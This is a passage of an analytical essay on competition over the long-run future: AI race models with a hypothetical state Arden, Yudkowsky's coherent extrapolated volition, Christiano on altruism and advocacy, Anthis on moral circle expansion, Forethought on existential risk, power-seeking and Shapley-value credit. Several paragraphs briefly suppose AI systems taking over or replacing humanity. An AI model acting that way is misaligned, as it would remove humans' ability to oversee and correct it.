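Suppose Arden's rival will race whatever Arden does. If Arden drops out, the rival can take a little more care, which raises the chance of survival from 80% to 85%, but Arden is certain to lose the race. With linear values, dropping out is worth at most 0.0085, even if the rival leaves Arden 1% of the resources. Racing is worth more than fifty times as much.

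Satiable values don't necessarily make it safe to drop out of the race either. If 1% would satisfy Arden but its rival might leave it nothing, Arden should drop out only if it is at least 91% confident that the rival would leave it the 1%. Few governments would be that confident about an enemy. So a state that wants very little can still have good reason to race if it can't get an agreement it trusts, especially if defeat would mean lasting tyranny.

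Karnofsky points out that someone worried mainly about safety might still want haste now, so that one country gets far enough ahead to slow down later. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this up to a point, since a leader whose advantage *Δ* is at least as large as *e* takes full precautions. But it also shows how the plan can fail. A careful team that starts behind and catches up without gaining a large lead increases the danger. If both sides speed up equally, neither gets a larger lead. And a leader that gets far ahead must use the time for safety, though it could use it to extend its lead instead.

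Robin Hanson argues more generally in *Long Views Are Competitive* that people who care about the distant future should pay more attention to competition than others do, because a small disadvantage can be fatal if it lasts. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the year, but it is much less likely to survive for decades.

This is a good reason to worry about permanent disadvantages, but it doesn't justify unlimited risk for a temporary lead. Losing a year to safety testing matters only if the country can't catch up later, so the argument for racing relies heavily on the belief that whoever builds advanced AI first will be able to keep its advantage.

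The case for racing is strongest for someone who thinks that alignment is easy, that the rival would do terrible things if it won, and that no agreement would hold. If racing didn't reduce the chance of survival, it would be worth 0.538 to Arden with linear values, compared with 0.45 for sharing. Anyone who holds all three beliefs should examine them carefully, because they also make racing most exciting and profitable.

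### Leaving nothing to fight over

People would have less reason to race if it didn't matter who built the first superintelligent system. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a proposal in 2004 for what such a system should do, and one of his aims was to give people no motive to fight over its initial design.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) argues that the system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The programmers shouldn't choose a list of moral principles for it, because they might choose badly and leave humanity regretting it forever. The paper calls programmers "ordinary shmucks" whose wishes should count for no more than anyone else's. The system would act on people's wishes only where they fit together. If it found that people wouldn't want such a system, it would replace itself with something they would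 want or shut down.

Yudkowsky considers a man called Dennis, who thinks it is fair for him to own the world. Nobody else would accept a rule that favors Dennis by name. Each selfish person would prefer a rule that favors them instead, but they can't all have that, so the best general rule any of them can propose is to ignore such claims.

If two rivals were both certain to build this system, neither would gain by building it first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, their enmity would be zero, and they could take full precautions.

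Each side would still have to believe that the other would build a system to serve all humanity, and an ambitious government would promise that whether or not it meant it. The proposal also can't satisfy someone who wants to win for its own sake, or who expects everyone else's considered wishes to overrule their own. People could fight over whose wishes should count, since a system that consults only humans alive today gives no direct say to animals, digital minds or later generations.

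The proposal also has technical and philosophical problems. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that such a system would be extremely difficult to build and that human values might not converge. It also notes that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. A later version, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the idea only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI system with complicated goals. A team in a hurry is unlikely to have good grounds for that confidence.

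Any credible commitment that narrows the gap between what the winner and the loser get will reduce the incentive to cut corners. The joint laboratory and the guaranteed share of resources from earlier proposals would both do this, without requiring anyone to calculate what humanity would want.

### Agreeing to slow down

Rivals that can't remove the motive to race might still agree to race more slowly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge into joint projects or agree to take more precautions than any would take alone. In Arden's example, such an agreement cuts the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%.

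Agreements need monitoring, which seems to conflict with the finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust. But a slowdown mainly requires each side to know what precautions the other is taking. An inspector could in principle check those without publishing how capable each team's systems are, though it may be hard to judge whether precautions are adequate without knowing the capabilities they have to contain.

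Governments may also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If negotiators took four years to agree on a treaty, it could end up regulating systems nobody used any more. The side that was slightly behind when talks began could also be slightly ahead by then, and no longer want the terms it had asked for.

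## What to work on: a larger total, better values or a larger share

Someone with one career or fortune to spend on the long-run future can try to make a good future more likely, for example by preventing a war or an AI disaster. They can also try to change what future people value, or to gain influence for their own side. Preventing a disaster helps almost everyone with a stake in the future, whereas more influence for one side means less for somebody else. Changing values is harder to classify, because it can be a contest between advocates or a way of making everyone's future better.

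### Two stories about why the future might be good

*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) describes two stories people tell about how the future could turn out well. In one, future people mostly want good lives for themselves, and they create a world that is good to live in by bargaining with each other. In the other, some future people are altruists with values broadly like Christiano's, and they use their influence to make the world good.

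Someone who believes the story about self-interest should help society run smoothly, with effective governments, efficient markets and people who know what makes them happy. Someone who believes the one about altruists should try to make future people more altruistic, or help altruists gain influence and prepare to use it.

Christiano thinks altruists matter more. He values a future in proportion to the number of happy people in it, and selfish people have little reason to create as many people as their resources could support. Self-interest also doesn't ensure that new minds enjoy their lives. Nearly all resources could go to machines that experience nothing, or to minds that crave survival but feel no joy. He suspects altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources.

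He still doesn't make spreading altruism his main priority, because he expects it to win anyway. As in his strategy-stealing argument, competition needn't favour selfishness, since altruists have as much reason as anyone to gather resources. But he thinks it favours patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about later generations may have more children. Over a thousand years, people who care about the distant future should gain influence relative to those who don't. He also thinks most people's wishes for the distant future are fairly decent. He guesses that a successful bargain among them would be about a tenth as good, by his own values, as a future that followed his values entirely.

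Christiano argues that patience hasn't become dominant yet because animals and organisations rarely plan backwards from distant goals, and because children and new employees don't reliably inherit the values of those who came before them. Machines that could copy their values exactly wouldn't have these problems. A commenter objected that people would have to build such machines before competition had changed human values much, and that the machines might be too inefficient to survive against rivals of a different design. Christiano replied that people would probably manage it, and put his confidence between 50% and 90%.

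Forethought points out that patience can serve any aim, including a mistaken ideology, and that its advantage takes time to build. If people make the most important decisions soon and nobody can reverse them, patient savers won't have overtaken anyone by then. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges every premise of Christiano's argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. The timing problem looks especially serious because, if lock-in comes early, the outcome depends on what powerful people value when it happens, regardless of what competition would have favoured over the next thousand years.

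### Advocates against advocates

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) considers people who try to make others care more about animals, God or their ancestors, hoping the change will last long enough to affect how society uses its resources. He finds this far-fetched, and he thinks it wouldn't be particularly desirable even if possible.

One reason for doubt is that advocates often work against each other. If one group campaigns to fill distant galaxies with happy minds and another campaigns to leave them untouched, their efforts may cancel out, like the two colleagues' donations for and against gun control. But neither group can safely stop while the other continues.

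Christiano has another reason to hold back from converting other people to his values. He accepts that some of his values came from accidents, such as his childhood experiences, and he cares less about those values. He also believes in reciprocity, which makes him more supportive of what his peers want. Someone with these views gains less by converting others.

His estimate of a tenth makes this position harder to defend, though. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would be a tenth as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, but giving everyone the right values would raise it to 80%. Someone who accepts Christiano's estimate therefore can't dismiss advocacy on the grounds that there is little to gain. They have to argue that it is too difficult, that opponents will cancel it out, or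 that it is unfair to people with other values.

Advocacy wouldn't cancel out if most thoughtful people ended up on the same side. In a dialogue in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), a character called Alice argues this about effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. She thinks their political donations would mostly go to one side because they have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking. For example, she says half of Americans are creationists, but she expects that fewer than 5% of effective altruists are.

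She may be right about donors within the movement, but people outside it can still respond with their own donations, and a united movement gives them more reason to. She also explains the donors' agreement partly by their demographics, so that agreement is only weak evidence that they have chosen the right side.

### Widening the circle

Jacy Reese Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people come to care about beings they once ignored. Anthis (2018), in *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through artificial intelligence alignment*, defends advocacy to expand the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take seriously. Anthis worries that the circle will never grow to include some of the minds that people create. For example, a sophisticated program that mines asteroids might be able to suffer but would have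 no face to show it. Powerful beings might also create weaker ones to work for them, to entertain them, or to threaten a rival who cares about the weaker beings.

These risks lead him to put the expected value of the far future close to zero. If he is right, preventing extinction does little good on average, whereas widening the moral circle could turn some of the worst possible futures into some of the best. He rejects the reply that survival keeps humanity's options open, because it keeps bad options open too and so is valuable only if we expect people to choose well.

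Anthis doesn't think widening the moral circle involves much conflict. People care deeply about their religion or their family, but he never hears anyone say, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" He thinks most people exclude strange minds without feeling strongly about it, and are often happy to change. He adds that some people also oppose work on AI alignment, so that work isn't free of conflict either.

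People may resist extending moral concern to more beings more strongly once doing so costs them money. Hardly anyone says they wish chickens harm, yet people kill them in enormous numbers. A company that ran a billion digital workers would have far more to lose than someone who likes cheap chicken, so serious opposition might appear only when advocates of wider moral concern began to succeed.

However, advocates may need only modest success. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* suggests that fairly little concern for suffering might make a big difference. As with epsilon-magnanimity, even a slight concern for digital workers could be enough to get them treated well if doing so took few resources. Persuading someone to replace the temples they want with happy minds would be harder, because by their present values they would lose everything.

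Concern for suffering may be hard to spread on its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects values to spread together, so that someone who learns about effective altruism is also more likely to read about consequentialism. A person willing to protect digital minds might therefore resist a campaign that seemed to promote a whole philosophy.

Anthis admits that technical research is probably easier than changing society, and considers this the best argument for working on alignment instead. He doesn't think work on values can wait until AI is safe, because the designers of an AI system might fix its values permanently, and space settlers might leave too fast for later moral ideas to reach them. He also argued in 2018 that an extra person could achieve more in a field with very few people in it. At the time, his institute was the only organisation he knew of in the effective altruism community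 that was explicitly committed to widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future.

### When different groups get different galaxies

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this rule.

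Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. If an action changes these from *P*₁ and *K*₁ to *P*₂ and *K*₂, the expected value changes by (*P*₂ − *P*₁)*K*₁ + *P*₂(*K*₂ − *K*₁). The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the whole future 5% worse. If *K*₁ is 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. The government would do more harm than good, but under Bostrom's rule we should create it.

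The rule would be safe if every likely future were either nearly perfect or nearly worthless, because there would be no 5% losses. Bostrom himself has said that the idea of existential risk is less useful if possible futures vary continuously in value. One reason to expect no likely futures in between is that the best use of resources might be far better than almost any other. Forethought calls this best use "valorium". If it were a thousand times better than everything else, a future without it would achieve only about a thousandth of the possible value.

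But different groups may divide up space and use their shares differently. If a group that makes valorium has a tenth of the galaxies, the future is about a tenth as good as possible, and if the group has a fifth, the future is about a fifth as good. Individuals may also split their own resources between selfish and moral aims. The future could therefore have almost any value between nothing and the maximum, and people can improve it in ways other than preventing a catastrophe.

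Even a slightly larger share could then be worth a lot. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and the group that makes valorium is on course to get 10% of the resources. Raising its share to 11% does as much good as cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 12%. (If value has a ceiling, a larger share may matter much less, provided the other groups don't create anything terrible.)

But every group can make this argument, because each thinks its favourite use of resources is the best. If ten groups each have a tenth of the galaxies, they can't all raise their shares to 11%. People who accept the argument may compete harder, and neutral observers couldn't say the total had improved unless they knew which group was right.

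Many of Forethought's practical suggestions avoid this problem because they protect several groups at once. They include the delay in dividing up space described earlier, requiring governments to renew major treaties from time to time, and encouraging moral reflection before lock-in. *How to Make the Future Better* also suggests that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and have several branches of government oversee it. Someone unsure of their own values, or of their side's chance of winning, could support all of these. Forethought also wants responsible, humble and morally motivated people to design any lasting institutions. This is harder to agree on, because most factions would describe their own leaders that way.

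None of this work matters in the long run if its effects fade. Forethought thinks that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI systems taking over. These are personal judgements that nobody has the data to test. But a sceptic who dismisses work on values because they believe only extinction has permanent effects would also have little long-term reason to work on AI alignment, since AI systems that replaced humans could continue a civilisation of their own.

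### What a hundredfold more power would buy

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse work out what a person might achieve by seeking as much power as they can. They conclude that most people would do more good in other ways, even if they expect almost everyone else to want the wrong things.

They first consider a world in which people with different values would never come to agree, however well they reflected. Suppose you have a billionth of all the power. The future is on track to be a hundred-millionth as good, by your values, as it would be if you had all the power. That is ten times your share, because you might influence a major decision or gain from moral trade. If you spend your life seeking power and end up with a hundred times as much, the future becomes a millionth as good.

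MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider a world in which a fair proportion of humans, AI systems and aliens would come to agree on what is good and act on it. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would add a millionth of the possible value, as much as a lifetime of seeking power added in the other world. Improving a surviving future by slightly more than a millionth of the possible value would add the same amount. They think a dedicated person can add more value than this.

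That seems possible but far from certain. If 10,000 people spent their careers on safety and together raised the chance of survival by ten percentage points, they would have raised it by an average of one in 100,000 each. The 10% is also a rough guess. MacAskill once put it below 1%, later moved close to 10%, and now says 5% to 10%. If it were 1%, each person would have to raise the chance of survival ten times as much to match the power-seeker.

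The comparison also assumes that a millionth of the possible value is worth the same in both worlds. The best possible future in the world without agreement is one where you control everything, while in the world with agreement it is the one that many different minds would consider best. These two futures have no obvious common scale of value.

Let *q* be the chance that minds would agree, and let *u* be how much you value the best future without agreement relative to the best future with it. Let *g* be the fraction of the possible value you could add by ordinary good work in the world with agreement. If ordinary good work adds value only in that world, and seeking power adds value only in the world without agreement, seeking power is better when (1 − *q*) × *u* × 10^−6 is greater than *q* × *g*. Suppose *g* is 10^−5, ten times the 10^−6 that the power-seeker adds. If the two worlds are equally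 likely, seeking power is better only if *u* is above 10. If the chance of agreement is only 10%, seeking power is better if *u* is above about 1.1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a second reason for concentrating on the world with agreement, though they call this one much more debatable. In effect, it is that *u* may be low. MacAskill thinks that if minds wouldn't converge, his own considered wishes would probably be closer to common sense, and he would care less about what happened on a cosmic scale.

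Other people might set *u* much higher. Anthis doubts that he would care much about an objectively correct morality even if one existed, and says he wouldn't feel compelled to create suffering even if that morality required it. Someone with this attitude might see little appeal in a future that other minds had agreed on. The calculation is most persuasive to people who want to do whatever is good, even if it differs from what they now believe is good.

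The calculation also treats power as useless in the world with agreement, although a rich person there could pay for a great deal of safety research. This makes seeking power look worse than it is. But the calculation also leaves out what happens when many people follow the same plan. Power is zero-sum when we measure it as a share of the world's total. If everyone tried to increase their share a hundredfold, the average share wouldn't rise, and the struggle could make survival less likely.

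MacAskill adds in a footnote that the argument doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful. Suppose the head of an AI company has one ten-thousandth of all power and could raise that to 1%. Even if the value of the future rose only in proportion, this would add almost 1% of the possible value, as that person judges it, about 1,000 times as much as the good work in the earlier example. So the argument mainly discourages people whose ambitions would hardly affect the future, and does little to restrain those who might take over. To stop them, other people would have to rely on laws, rivals and staff who refuse to help.

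Powerful people may also tell themselves that they are seeking power for their group. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss whether humans might agree with one another but not with AI systems or aliens, or whether only people of one nation or religion might agree. If only your compatriots would ever come to share your values, your country's victory would get you nearly everything you want. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement limited to one group is fairly unlikely, because the best future is probably such a narrow target that a shared culture wouldn't be enough to make people converge on it. Something about the world would have to lead them to it, such as better arguments for the correct view, and those arguments should persuade foreigners too.

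This is a good reply to someone who wants their nation to win because they think it would find the best possible future, but it is less convincing to someone who fears that a rival would be cruel. Two countries could both fall far short of the best future and still differ greatly in how they treated dissidents or digital minds.

### Sharing the credit

Altruists can compete even when they want the same thing. Suppose two foundations can each afford to pay for a vaccine trial. A foundation's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. If either foundation had stayed out, the other would have paid for the trial, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the trial happened only because foundations were willing to pay for it.

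In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide the gains from joint work. He supposed that the participants arrive one at a time, and credited each with whatever it adds when it arrives. A participant's Shapley value is its average credit over all the possible orders of arrival. Whichever of the two foundations arrives first makes the trial possible, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

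Suppose the trial is worth 10 units.

| Who could pay for the trial | Counterfactual impact of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Either foundation alone | 0 | 5 |
| Only both together | 10 | 5 |

The counterfactual impacts add up to 0 in one case and 20 in the other, although the trial is worth 10 in both. The Shapley values always add up to 10.

Double counting can lead foundations to waste money. Suppose the trial is worth 10 and needs both foundations, and each could instead do work worth 6 on its own. As long as one stays in, the other would sacrifice 10 to gain 6 by leaving. Both may therefore stay, although they would have achieved 12 by working separately. They could have seen this by comparing each foundation's Shapley value of 5 with the 6 it could achieve alone.

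Shapley values can mislead too, especially after someone has made an irreversible decision. If one foundation has already paid for the whole trial, a payment from a second foundation achieves nothing, even if the Shapley formula gives the second foundation half the credit. If the trial needs two payments and one has already arrived, the second adds the full 10 and is worth making. Shapley values are useful when funders plan together or want to share credit fairly. A funder that can't change what the others do should consider what difference its own money would make.

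Credit for a particular project is zero-sum, but the benefit to patients isn't. Two foundations that care only about patients have nothing to fight over. If each wants to be known as the one that paid for a vaccine, though, credit becomes a positional good.

Even without such rivalry, they can do badly by failing to talk. Suppose either could pay for the trial, worth 10, and each also has another project, worth 4. If one pays for the trial and the other funds its own project, together they achieve 14. If both pay for the trial, they achieve only 10, and if each leaves the trial to the other and funds its own project, they achieve only 8.

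Much the same is true of jobs. Christiano (2013), in *Replaceability*, looks beyond the immediate effects of taking a job to its effects on the job market and other parts of the economy. Suppose Priya would do work worth 10 in a post and Tom would do work worth 8. Choosing Priya adds 2 within the post, but the total also depends on what the other person does instead. If Tom's other work would be worth 5 and Priya's 3, the total is 15 when she gets the post and 11 when he does, so she adds 4. If Priya's other work would be worth 8, the total would be 16 with Tom in the post, and she would do more good by leaving it to him.

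Competition for grants can do good if it directs money to better projects. Suppose ten charities apply for a $1 million grant, and each spends $50,000 worth of staff time on its application. If the best charity does three times as much good per dollar as the average one, funding it does as much good as $3 million of average work, or $2.5 million after subtracting the $500,000 spent on applications. That is far better than drawing lots, which would do $1 million worth of average work in expectation. If the best charity is only 20% better than average, the competition does just $700,000 worth after subtracting the same amount, and the funder should draw lots.

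These calculations assume that the funder can tell which charity is best and that everyone agrees on what "best" means. If the funder rewards the most persuasive application, each charity has a reason to spend more on persuasion, and the money may go to a worse project. If the charities have different moral aims, a grant to one can be a loss by another's values, even if the winner does excellent work.
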